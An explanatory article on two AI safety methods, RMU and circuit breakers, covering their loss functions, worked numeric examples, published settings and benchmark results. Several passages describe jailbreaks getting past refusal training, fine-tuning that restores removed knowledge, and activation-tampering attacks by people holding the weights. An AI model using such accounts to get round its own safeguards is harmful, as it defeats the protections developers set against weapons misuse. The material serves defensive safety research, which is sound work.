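# Representation-based unlearning: how RMU and circuit breakers work, and why they can make a language model write nonsense

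## What are RMU and circuit breakers, and what are they for?

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) and circuit breakers are two ways of retraining a finished language model so that it stops being useful for chosen dangerous purposes. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and many partner institutions published RMU in 2024 as a way to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks from a model. A few months later, researchers at the company Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety published circuit breakers, which are meant more broadly to stop a model partway through any kind of harmful answer, regardless of the trick used to elicit it.

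RMU and circuit breakers push the numbers inside a model away from their normal values when it processes dangerous text. Most safety training shows a model examples of the reply its developers want, but these two methods don't train the model on what to write then, so its output is often gibberish.

### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses a learned table to convert each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. The vectors at these intermediate stages are the model's activations, or representations. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use the two words interchangeably in *A Primer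 on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it on:

vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that "doesn't do any processing itself" but that layers read from and write to. The paper also notes that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer actively removes it. So if an early layer writes something strange and large, every layer above receives it as part of its input.

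After the last layer, the model uses another learned table to turn the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, which the software uses to pick the next token. The process then repeats with that token added to the text. Any final vector produces logits, so the model still outputs a token when the vector is garbled.

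Two measurements of vectors come up constantly in work on RMU and circuit breakers. The norm is a vector's length, and the cosine similarity is how closely two vectors point the same way:

‖a‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + …)

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Take the vector (3, 4), whose norm is 5. The vector (6, 8) is twice as long and has cosine similarity 1 with it, because it points the same way. The vector (−4, 3) has the same norm as (3, 4) but is at right angles to it, so their cosine similarity is 0. Real activations have hundreds to tens of thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. RMU pushes activations on dangerous text toward a fixed random vector of a chosen length, while circuit breakers push the cosine similarity between the new activations and the original ones to 0.

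Models rescale the vector before each block processes it, a step called layer normalization. A block therefore responds more to the ratios between the vector's entries than to the vector's original length.

A model's activations change with every text, but its weights, the learned tables and matrices that produce the activations, change only when someone trains the model further. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small data set. A program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model does the wrong thing, and adjusts the weights to lower it. The loss usually depends on the model's output, but in RMU and circuit breakers it depends on activations at intermediate layers. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies RMU among "activation-based" methods, separate from those that target the output text or the output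 probabilities.

### What "unlearning" promises

The idea of machine unlearning gained ground through privacy law. Someone asks a company to delete their data, and the company has already trained a model on it. The clean solution is to throw the model away and train a new one without that data. Call the full training data D, the part to delete the forget set F, and everything else the retain set R. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the standard definitions. Unlearning is exact if the procedure yields the same distribution over models as training from scratch on R would. (It has to be a distribution, because training involves chance.) Unlearning is approximate if the two distributions lie within some tolerance τ of each other:

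Dist(unlearned model, model retrained on R) ≤ τ

Retraining a large language model is far too expensive to repeat for each request. Developers can reduce the cost by splitting the data into parts and saving copies of the model during training, so that they only have to retrain from a copy that was never trained on the forget set. But Qiu and colleagues note that this doesn't help with a model that has already finished training.

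Most remaining methods fine-tune the model on a loss with two terms. A forget term makes the model worse in some way on the forget set, and a retain term limits changes to its behavior on the retain set. The simplest forget term, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the forget texts less likely. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) warns that this tends to wreck unrelated abilities along with the target. RMU and circuit breakers also use two terms but apply them to the model's activations.

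Both methods also depart considerably from the original idea. Nobody can list the documents from which a model learned virology, so in *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used only a sample of text on each subject as the forget set for RMU: biology papers for one domain, and passages about offensive hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub for the other. The retain set came from Wikipedia. The hope is that unlearning the sample will remove knowledge of the whole subject. They did not try this with chemistry because, Time reported, they judged dangerous chemistry to be much harder to separate from general chemistry, and the potential damage to be smaller. The circuit breaker set is even further from the privacy case, since it consists of examples of harmful behavior, with no claim that the model ever trained on them.

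Yoon and colleagues think neither RMU nor circuit breakers should be called "unlearning". They reserve that term for deleting the influence of a precisely specified set of data, and they class both methods as obfuscation of internal representations. They seem right about the terminology, since there is no model retrained without the data to compare against. But it is less clear that a developer worried about weapons should want such a model. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may be able to rebuild a dangerous capability by recombining harmless knowledge it retains, so even perfect retraining could leave the danger in place. The developer wants the capability gone, and experiments have to test whether RMU achieves that.

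### Why not just train the model to refuse?

Refusal training is the usual safeguard. Developers fine-tune the model to answer dangerous requests with a readable refusal, such as an apology. But the model still has the information. Li and colleagues illustrate this with Yi-34B, an openly available chat model. It refused one biosecurity question and one cybersecurity question, then answered both under an automated attack that had full access to the model. Attacks that get around refusals are called jailbreaks.

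Unlearning is supposed to make jailbreaks pointless. If the knowledge is gone, an attacker who defeats the refusal finds nothing behind it.

According to Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, refusal training leaves the internal states that produce harmful text intact and reachable, and training against known attacks tends to fail on new ones. Circuit breakers target the harmful states themselves, on the grounds that these do not depend on which attack produced them. This assumes that harmful answers on a topic always involve roughly the same activations. The argument weakens if an attacker can get the same text through different activations.

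Circuit breakers serve as a backup to refusals. If a model already refuses well, Zou and colleagues add refusals to the retain set, so that the model still declines in the ordinary way and the circuit breaker acts only when a refusal has failed. They describe it as then steering the model "towards incoherent or refusal representations", so they accepted incoherence as a possible outcome from the start.

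### From CUT to circuit breakers

Both methods descend from representation engineering, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its premise is that directions in activation space correspond to recognizable things, such as a tendency to refuse. Adding or subtracting a vector along such a direction changes how the model behaves. Zou and colleagues also trained models with losses on the models' internal representations, an approach that RMU and circuit breakers build on.

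The first unlearning method to come out of this, before RMU, was CUT, which was released with WMDP in March 2024. According to DailyAI, the name is short for Contrastive Unlearn Tuning. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter explained in *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* that CUT retrains a model to behave like a novice in the dangerous subjects. CUT steered the model's activations in a supposedly novice-like direction.

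Li and colleagues report that further tests contradicted this explanation. CUT worked because it made the activations longer, and the direction hardly mattered. When they replaced the novice direction with a random one of the same norm, the method worked as well as before. This simplified version is RMU. Similar explanations of either method deserve caution, because this appealing story about what a model had been taught to "be" had little to do with why the training worked.

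Circuit breakers followed in June 2024, three months after WMDP. Zou, Long Phan and Dan Hendrycks are authors on both papers, and the later one describes circuit breakers as an expansion of RMU into a family of techniques. From that family it recommends representation rerouting, which does not use the random target vector.

### The benchmarks

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) contains 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The first release had 4,157, according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to produce.

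The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They cover its precursors, neighboring topics and components, because a public list of questions about how to build weapons would itself be a hazard. The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive and used them as a private check. A small model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after RMU, which is decent evidence that the biology proxy tracks the dangerous knowledge it stands in for.

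Guessing scores 25%, so that is the target for unlearning. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They are more careful about high scores, since a model might know the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan. Low scores also need careful interpretation, because the test only compares the logits for the letters A, B, C and D and counts the highest as the answer. The model never writes a sentence, so a model that never learned any virology and one that produces nonsense when virology is mentioned can both score 25%.

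MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has the same four-choice format, so random guessing also scores about 25%. It covers academic subjects from college biology to law, and researchers use it to check whether unlearning has damaged knowledge the model should keep. Its virology and computer security questions are the most informative for this purpose, because they are closely related to the knowledge RMU is meant to remove.

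MT-Bench tests how well a model answers questions over several turns of conversation. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, grades the replies out of 10. (Li and colleagues give the maximum as 9, but they report a score of 9.13 for GPT-4.) MT-Bench is the only one of the four benchmarks in which good prose raises the score, and its questions cover ordinary topics.

The main test for circuit breakers is HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests with a standard set of attacks. A classifier model labels each reply by whether it complies with the request. The share of replies that comply is the attack success rate, so lower is better. Zou and colleagues also checked the labels by hand. Harmless gibberish counts as a successful defense, just as a polite refusal does.

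### Two kinds of attacker

How much protection either method offers depends on the attacker's access to the model. Some users reach a model only through a company's interface, where they can see its text and perhaps its logits, but not its activations. The company controls which model it serves and when to apply unlearning. Even if it lets customers fine-tune the model, it can run RMU again afterwards to remove any unlearned knowledge that fine-tuning restored. It can also keep an unmodified version for vetted security researchers and virologists, as Li and colleagues recommend, because much of this knowledge has legitimate uses.

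Other attackers have the weights, usually because the developer released them. They can fine-tune the model, inspect its activations, and alter them, and the developer can no longer control how they use it.

"The WMDP Benchmark", the paper that introduced RMU, makes its main claims about models used through the company's interface. For released weights, it claims only that unlearning would hinder people who use the model as released, and it explicitly excludes people who retrain it. The paper also reports that retraining brought the knowledge back. The newsletter had said more bluntly in March that CUT "does not mitigate risks from open-source models".

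Zou and colleagues were more ambitious and tested several attacks that need the weights, including ones that tamper directly with the model's activations. But none of their attacks fine-tunes the model, and they limit their claims to single-turn conversations. Li and colleagues put their RMU-unlearned models online for anyone to download, so outside researchers could attack them with access to the weights, regardless of the paper's threat model.

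## How does RMU change a model's activations?

RMU is ordinary fine-tuning except for its loss, which depends only on activations at a single layer. Li and colleagues call this layer ℓ. RMU starts with two identical copies of a model. One stays frozen as a record of the original activations, and training changes the other.

### The algorithm

Before training starts, the program draws a random vector u of the same size as the model's activations. Each entry is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and dividing the vector by its own norm gives it a length of 1. The program keeps this u for the whole run. It then repeats three steps a few hundred times:

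1. Run a batch of forget texts through the trainable copy up to layer ℓ, and measure how far each token's activation is from the target c·u.
2. Run a batch of retain texts through both copies up to layer ℓ, and measure how far apart the two copies' activations are for each token.
3. Combine the two measurements into one loss and adjust the weights to lower it.

The measurement on the forget texts is the forget loss:

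L_forget = average over forget texts of (1/L_f) Σₜ ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

M_updated(t) is the trainable copy's activation for token t at layer ℓ, and L_f is the number of tokens in the text. The vector u has length 1, so the target c·u has length c. The double bars denote the norm of the difference between the two vectors, which is squared here. The forget loss is zero only if every token of every forget text has the same activation, c·u.

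The retain loss has the same form, but the target is now the frozen copy's activation for the same token, M_frozen(t):

L_retain = average over retain texts of (1/L_r) Σₜ ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

L_r is again the number of tokens. The full loss is a weighted sum:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The retain weight α controls how heavily changes on ordinary text count against the gains on forget text.

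Training changes only the MLP weights in layer ℓ and the two layers before it, so all the layers above ℓ keep their original weights. Li and colleagues chose the MLPs because they believe that MLPs store a model's knowledge. They found that updating only these weights was sufficient, and it saves memory. To unlearn both biology and cybersecurity, training alternates between the two subjects with each update.

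### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers and activations with only two entries. Let u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target is (6, 8). A token in a virology paper has the activation (2, −1). Its entries are 4 and 9 below the target's, so its forget loss is 16 + 81 = 97. Suppose one training step moves the activation a fifth of the way to the target, to (2.8, 0.8). The loss falls to 3.2² + 7.2² = 62.08. The activation's norm grows from 2.2 to 2.9, and its cosine similarity with u rises from 0.18 to 0.80.

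But training can move an activation only by changing the weights, and the model uses the same weights for every text, so the step also shifts activations on ordinary text. Say a token in a Wikipedia article moves from (1, 3) to (1.1, 2.9). The retain loss was 0 at the start, when the two copies were identical, and is now 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With α = 1200, that adds 24 to the total loss, which still falls from 97 to 86.08. If the token had moved twice as far, the retain term would have been 96 and the total would have risen to 158.08. A large α therefore favors weight changes that strongly affect forget text and barely affect anything else.

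### The published settings

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models:

| Model | Layer ℓ | Target length c | Retain weight α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1200 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1600 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 |

*The WMDP Benchmark* reports a search over layers from the third to the last and over 150, 300 and 500 updates, with α tuned for each model. It gives no rule for predicting good values on a new model. The values of c differ widely, from 6.5 for Zephyr to 300 for Mixtral at the same layer number. The same c can be large or small relative to a model's original activations, and this relative size matters a lot.

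Li and colleagues tracked activation norms during RMU training on Yi-34B. After around 200 updates, the norms rose sharply on forget text. On general biology and general programming texts, they stayed close to those of the frozen model, even though neither kind of text was in the retain set. That is encouraging, but the norm is a coarse check because an activation can change direction without changing length.

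### Everything goes to one point

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split the forget loss into two parts. Write z₁, z₂, … for the activations of the forget tokens in a batch and z̄ for their average. Then, up to a constant factor:

average of ‖zⱼ − c·u‖² = ‖z̄ − c·u‖² + average of ‖zⱼ − z̄‖²

Lowering ‖z̄ − c·u‖² moves the average activation toward the target, and lowering the spread around that average makes the activations more alike, whatever the tokens were. If training fully succeeds, the layers above ℓ receive the same vector for every forget token, so nothing in that vector distinguishes one forgotten fact from another.

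Shkabrii and colleagues tested how RMU affects facts closely related to the ones it is meant to remove. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 1,024 invented people, each with one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors. Then they tried to remove the occupations of 256 people while keeping the same people's majors. RMU brought accuracy on the occupations close to guessing, but accuracy on the majors also fell, from 99% to 19%, where guessing gives 12.5%. Tuning the layer and the other settings didn't prevent this drop. Their method, PINT, kept accuracy on the majors at 97%. It trains the final-layer activations to carry no information about the next token, but doesn't require them all to be the same.

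This test is hard by design, since the forget and retain questions contain the same names. Virology papers and Wikipedia articles are much easier to tell apart. But the test does show that RMU's forget loss cannot single out one fact in a sentence, because it acts on every token of every forget text, including the harmless ones.

### Why Wikipedia is the retain set

Li and colleagues found that RMU worked better when the retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, than when it was harmless text related to the forget set. The related texts they collected were general biology papers for one subject and code-sharing pages on topics like databases and operating systems for the other. They explain this by saying that a retain set too similar to the forget set lets the model relearn what it is supposed to lose.

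Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, had the same problem with Adaptive RMU, their variant of the method. Using the same-subject retain sets, they tried every layer of Zephyr-7B from the third to the last. For 26 of the 29 layers, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions stayed within two points of the original 63.7%. For the other three, it dropped further, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58.1% to between 29% and 38%.

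They attribute this to overlapping text, having found that the forget and retain sets share many words and word pairs. This fits the form of the loss. If the same phrases appear in both sets, the forget loss pushes their activations toward c·u while the retain loss, with its weight of 1200, holds them where they were. Training then either leaves the model unchanged or damages it throughout. Wikitext avoids this conflict, but it contains little text that would protect harmless subjects close to the forgotten one, such as introductory virology.

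### Why a random target is enough

A random target is enough because the increase in norm causes the unlearning, as the tests on CUT showed. Li and colleagues suggest that activations with very large norms in early layers are hard for later layers to process.

Suppose a token's activation in the residual stream has norm 5 and the MLPs add a vector of norm 100 to it. Later layers rescale the stream before processing it, so the extra length alone wouldn't disrupt them. But after rescaling, the original content makes up only about a twentieth of the next layer's input. Almost any large vector would have this effect, even one that doesn't represent anything.

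The target needs to stay the same from step to step. *Beyond Forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a close relative of RMU in which the target is the original activation plus a scaled vector. With one fixed random vector, Zephyr-7B's average accuracy on WMDP biology and cybersecurity fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, and the new activations had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the old ones. With a new random vector at every step, the updates pushed in conflicting directions and canceled out, so accuracy stayed at 53.1% and the cosine similarity at 0.98.

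They also tried replacing the random vector with meaningful directions. In one run they used a direction in Zephyr's activations that separates true answers from false ones. WMDP accuracy fell to 28.2%, compared with 25.6% for a random vector in the same experiment, so the direction makes little difference to forgetting. It does affect other behavior, because the model became more accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In another run they used a direction associated with the instruction to name a country's capital. Afterwards Zephyr gave the right capital 69.0% of the time when shown a country with no instruction, up from 24.6%. Neither test involves weapons, so some of the added vector is presumably present on ordinary prompts too.

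Training is also necessary. When Dang and colleagues added the truthfulness vector to the activations without changing the weights, WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together. RMU's training makes the vector appear mainly on forget text. In effect, the three MLPs learn to detect the forbidden subject and output a large vector when it appears.

### How random is u?

The random vector u is less random than it sounds. Its entries are all drawn from between 0 and 1, so none is negative, and any two draws of u point in broadly similar directions. None of the papers gives a figure for this similarity, but it is easy to calculate.

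Take two such vectors a and b with d entries each. The average product of two independent random numbers between 0 and 1 is ½ × ½ = ¼, so a · b is about d/4. The average square of one such number is ⅓, so each vector has a norm of about √(d/3). Therefore:

cos(a, b) ≈ (d/4) / (d/3) = 0.75

Dividing the vectors by their norms doesn't change the angle between them. With 4,096 entries, the number in Zephyr's activations, almost every pair of draws has a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.77, or an angle of about 41 degrees. If the entries were equally likely to be negative or positive, the cosine similarity would be close to 0 and the angle close to 90 degrees. Every u also has a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with the vector whose entries are all equal.

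Repeating RMU with several random draws would be a weak test of whether direction matters, because the draws share most of their direction. Better support comes from CUT's novice direction and from the truthfulness vector, which researchers derived from the model's own activations. Dang and colleagues prove in *Beyond Forgetting* that a random vector is nearly at right angles to any meaningful direction, but their proof assumes a vector that is equally likely to point anywhere, so it doesn't cover the way RMU draws u. If someone redrew u at every step of RMU, the draws should cancel each other less, because the average of many draws is still a long vector along the equal-entries direction.

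*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) incorrectly describes the entries of RMU's random vector as normally distributed. Normally distributed entries can be negative, and two vectors drawn that way would be almost at right angles.

### How long should the target be, and at which layer?

Dang, Pham and colleagues varied c in Zephyr with the layer fixed at 7. A larger c lowered WMDP accuracy further and faster, but it also substantially lowered MMLU accuracy. It aligned the forget activations more closely with u, with cosine similarities clustering near 1.

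They derive the link between c and alignment by treating the layers above ℓ as roughly linear. A simpler explanation is that training never reaches the target exactly, and the same leftover error turns the activation away from u less when the target is longer. Suppose the error has norm 3 and is at right angles to u. The cosine similarity between the activation and u is then 0.71 with c = 3, 0.91 with c = 6.5, and 0.995 with c = 30.

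With c kept at 6.5, RMU worked when the target layer was between 3 and 10 and failed when it was between 11 and 31. The difference comes from the activations' norms, which tend to grow with depth because each layer adds to the residual stream. In the early layers, activations on forget text started with norms below 6.5 and grew toward it during training. In the later layers, the activations started with norms above 6.5, and training hardly changed them.

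The paper doesn't really settle why training couldn't shorten the long activations instead. The likely reason is that the MLPs can only add to the residual stream. To turn an activation h into c·u, they have to add roughly c·u − h on top of their usual output. If h is short, this is nearly the same vector for every token, which should be easy to learn. If h is long, the MLPs have to cancel a large vector that differs from token to token.

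Dang and colleagues fix the problem in Adaptive RMU by making the target proportional to the original activation:

target = β · ‖M_frozen‖ · u

They tried 2, 3, 5 and 10 for the factor β and report results for 5. With β = 5, an activation of norm 2 gets a target of norm 10, and one of norm 40 gets a target of norm 200, so the target always has a larger norm than the activation it replaces. The retain loss is unchanged. The method needs no more compute than RMU, and researchers no longer have to search for a new c at every layer, though they still have to choose β by trial.

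At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, where ordinary RMU already works, the improvement is modest:

| Zephyr-7B, layer 7 | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

Lower is better on WMDP and higher is better on MMLU. Adaptive RMU's 23.7% on biology is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, so the drop below 25% isn't extra forgetting. The model also loses another 1.8 points on MMLU. The evidence for Adaptive RMU is stronger when the two methods are compared across layers. Averaged over layers 3 to 10, it lowered accuracy by 13.1% more than RMU on biology and 3.6% more on cybersecurity. Over layers 11 to 31, the further drops were 15.6% and 9.6%.

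Even with a scaled target, Adaptive RMU works much better at some layers than at others. On Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, it cut biology accuracy from 71.2% to about 28% at layers 5 and 6, with little loss on MMLU. At layers 10 to 13 accuracy stayed above 62%, and at most of the last seven layers it barely changed. On Yi-6B, accuracy was 26.1% at layer 7, 63.3% at layer 8 and 26.2% at layer 9, a gap that the theory doesn't predict. Anyone applying the method to a new model still has to search for a layer that works.

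### Does the recipe carry over to newer models?

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) compares RMU, Adaptive RMU and a new variant on four open models. It combines a model's WMDP and MMLU accuracy, each corrected for guessing, into one score that is high when WMDP accuracy is low and MMLU accuracy is high. The original models already score above zero because they get many WMDP questions wrong. A model with 62% on MMLU and chance accuracy on WMDP would score about 0.49.

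| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Atil and colleagues' variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

RMU clearly helped only on Mistral-7B, the model Zephyr was built from. It achieved almost nothing on the other three. The zeros mean that the training damaged the model so badly that its MMLU score fell to about the level of guessing.

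Some of these failures probably come from the settings. Adaptive RMU scores zero on Mistral-7B here, but Dang and colleagues applied it at layer 7 of the same model and got WMDP-Bio down to 26.3% while keeping MMLU at 55.7%. They also got good results on Llama-3-8B, so the very similar Llama-3.1-8B probably isn't immune. Qwen2.5-7B seems more resistant. In *Beyond Forgetting*, a method using a fixed random vector worked well on Zephyr and Mistral but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's WMDP accuracy only from 64.4% to 58.8%. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) tried RMU on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and tuned the target layer, the set of trainable layers and c separately.

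Atil and colleagues' variant makes two changes. A reinforcement learning procedure adjusts α during training, because they found that the best value differs a lot between models. And both losses use cosine similarity in place of squared distance:

forget loss per token = 1 − cos(M_updated(t), c·u)

Since cosine similarity ignores length, c drops out of this formula. The variant's success on three of the four models is therefore some evidence against the idea that RMU works by making activations longer. Turning them toward u may be enough. But adding a long vector along u is an easy way to turn an activation toward u, so the norms may have grown anyway, and Atil and colleagues don't report them.

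Other revisions keep the squared distance but change what goes into it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) removes the dominant directions from the activation before computing the forget loss, on the theory that further training easily reverses changes along those directions. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable parts, to find directions unrelated to the forget topic, and restricts the target to those directions. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) replaces u with a constructed direction and concentrates the push on selected entries of the activation.

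RMU may need a bigger change to work on content that isn't factual knowledge. Atil and colleagues tried an RMU-style loss on toxic language and reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. They then trained a simple classifier at each of several layers to find the direction that separates toxic from ordinary text. These directions differed considerably between layers, with most cosine similarities below 0.5, so changing the activations at one layer would miss much of the behavior. Their alternative method updates nine layers spread over the depth of the model and trains activations on toxic text to be at right angles to each layer's toxicity direction. It reduced toxicity by 6–24%, depending on the model.

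## How do circuit breakers reroute a model's activations?

Circuit breakers push a model's activations on harmful text toward a right angle to the original model's activations on the same text. Developers therefore need only examples of the harmful behavior to set this target, not a toxicity direction or RMU's random vector and target length.

### Interrupting an answer partway

A model writes a harmful answer one token at a time, so an attack has to keep working until the answer is complete. Zou and colleagues treat each token as another chance to stop the answer. Getting past the refusal doesn't help an attacker much if the model can no longer produce the activations it needs to write the next sentence.

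This also makes the training data easier to collect. Nobody can list every prompt that might trick a model into explaining how to build a bomb, but the explanations have a lot in common. Zou and colleagues therefore try to cover the harmful outputs instead of training on particular attacks.

### The algorithm

As in RMU, training starts with a frozen copy of the model and a trainable copy. But the trainable copy's original weights stay fixed too. Training changes only small added matrices, called adapters, using a technique known as low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Where a weight matrix W would turn an input vector x into Wx, LoRA adds a second term:

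output = W x + s · B A x

Here s is a fixed scale, A has r rows and B has r columns. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, A and B together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. The added term can change the output along at most 16 directions. Zou and colleagues found training A and B more stable than changing the weights directly, and better at preserving ordinary behavior. Developers can add s·BA to W after training, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

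The adapters go into every weight matrix of the attention and feed-forward blocks from layer 0 to layer 20. The models in the main experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, have 32 layers. The loss uses activations at layers 10 and 20. Write h for the frozen copy's activation and h′ for the trainable copy's activation on the same token. Each training step then works as follows:

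1. Run a batch from the circuit breaker set through both copies and compute the rerouting loss, ReLU(cos(h, h′)). ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others alone.
2. Run a batch from the retain set through both copies and compute the retain loss, ‖h − h′‖.
3. Add the two losses with weights c_s and c_r, and adjust the adapters to lower the total.

L = c_s · L_reroute + c_r · L_retain

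The weights change during training. At step t out of T:

c_s = α (1 − t/2T)
c_r = α · t/2T

With α = 10, the rerouting weight falls from 10 at the start to 7.5 halfway and 5 at the end, while the retain weight rises from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Training first disrupts the harmful activations and then increasingly repairs the damage to everything else. Even with equal weights at the end, the two losses don't have equal influence, because the rerouting loss can't exceed 1 and the retain loss has no upper limit.

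Zou and colleagues set α to 5 for Mistral and 10 for Llama-3. Training took 150 steps of 16 examples each, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

Other papers have adjusted this recipe. *BarrierSteer* (2026) keeps the 150 steps but applies the rerouting loss only at layer 20, and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports that its models needed 500 steps. The two losses can also be hard to balance. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) used circuit breakers to unlearn WMDP facts. In one run, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell and then abruptly recovered because the retain loss undid the earlier progress. Their retain set was web pages on computer science and technology, so this may be the same conflict that RMU has when the forget and retain texts are too similar.

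### A worked example

Suppose a token in a harmful reply originally has the activation (4, 3), and training turns it step by step without changing its length:

| New activation h′ | Cosine similarity with (4, 3) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (0, 5) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| (−3, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| (−4, 3) | −0.28 | 0 |

The loss reaches 0 at a right angle and stays at 0 beyond it, so training stops turning the activation further. Without ReLU, the loss would keep falling until the activation reached (−4, −3). That would be a poor place to stop, because that vector is the original with its signs flipped and still carries the same information.

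Suppose the activation has reached (0, 5), and the same weight changes have moved the activation of a token in an ordinary conversation from (1, 3) to (1.3, 3.4), a distance of 0.5. With α = 10, the total loss at the halfway point is 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 5.75, and the retain loss makes up about a fifth of it. At the end of training, the same activations would give a total loss of 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the retain loss would make up nearly half.

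### What the loss leaves open

The vectors (3, −4) and (−300, 400) would have worked as well as (−3, 4). With two entries, only two directions are at right angles to the original. With 4,096 entries, the vectors at right angles to it form a 4,095-dimensional space, and almost any unrelated vector is nearly at right angles too. The loss doesn't favor one over another. It also has no term that depends on the next token, so training doesn't specify what the model should write after the activations have changed. Zou and colleagues mention more meaningful targets, such as a refusal direction or the token that ends a reply, but leave them to future work.

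*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) places this loss in the older family of contrastive losses. These pull matching examples together and push mismatched ones apart until the distance between them reaches a set margin. Circuit breakers fit this pattern if the distance is 1 − cos(h, h′) and the margin is 1. The paper also notes that the loss doesn't separate the new harmful activations from harmless ones or make the new harmful activations resemble each other.

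They think this resemblance would encourage a uniform reply, such as a refusal or a warning. It may not be enough, because RMU pushes all activations on the forget data toward a single point, and the model still produces gibberish. The later layers would also have to turn that point into a readable reply.

RepBend, a related method, does group the harmful activations together, but it uses ordinary distance to measure how far they have moved. Distance has no maximum, so the loss can keep falling without limit, and Simko and colleagues report that training needs careful stopping rules. The rerouting loss avoids this problem because it can't go below 0.

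### Harmful replies without the requests

Zou and colleagues used a language model without safety training to write short harmful requests and replies in many categories. They removed examples too similar to HarmBench's requests so that the later tests would be fair.

Llama-3 posed a further problem because it already refuses well. When it processes a harmful request, its activations may reflect the coming refusal rather than the writing of harmful text, and training would then disrupt the refusal. The researchers therefore removed the requests from the training examples and kept the harmful replies. The model then processes a harmful answer as if it had already started to give one, as it would after a successful jailbreak. To address the same problem, Simko and colleagues instead attack the model's activations repeatedly during training, which brings out harmful states that plain requests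 wouldn't reach.

When a training example includes a request, the rerouting loss applies to the request's tokens as well as the reply's. A circuit breaker can therefore act before the model writes anything.

The retain set for both models contains UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, and XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. For Llama-3, it also includes refusals of harmful requests, which preserve the model's usual way of declining. Mistral had no refusal training to preserve, so its training left out both these refusals and the replies without requests.

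The choice of harmful examples largely determines what a circuit breaker stops. Zou and colleagues divided their harmful examples into six categories and trained a separate Llama-3 model on each. Each model best resisted attacks in the category it was trained on. Training on the broad category of harmful and illegal activities protected against other categories better than training on cybercrime did. For Mistral, it mattered less whether the attack matched the training category. These results weaken the claim that circuit breakers target harmful processes in general, at least for Llama-3.

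The same loss also works for other kinds of behavior. To stop AI agents from taking harmful actions, Zou and colleagues added examples of harmful function calls, which are commands a model writes to operate other software. For a model that also accepts images, they added images paired with harmful requests and replies.

### Which parts matter?

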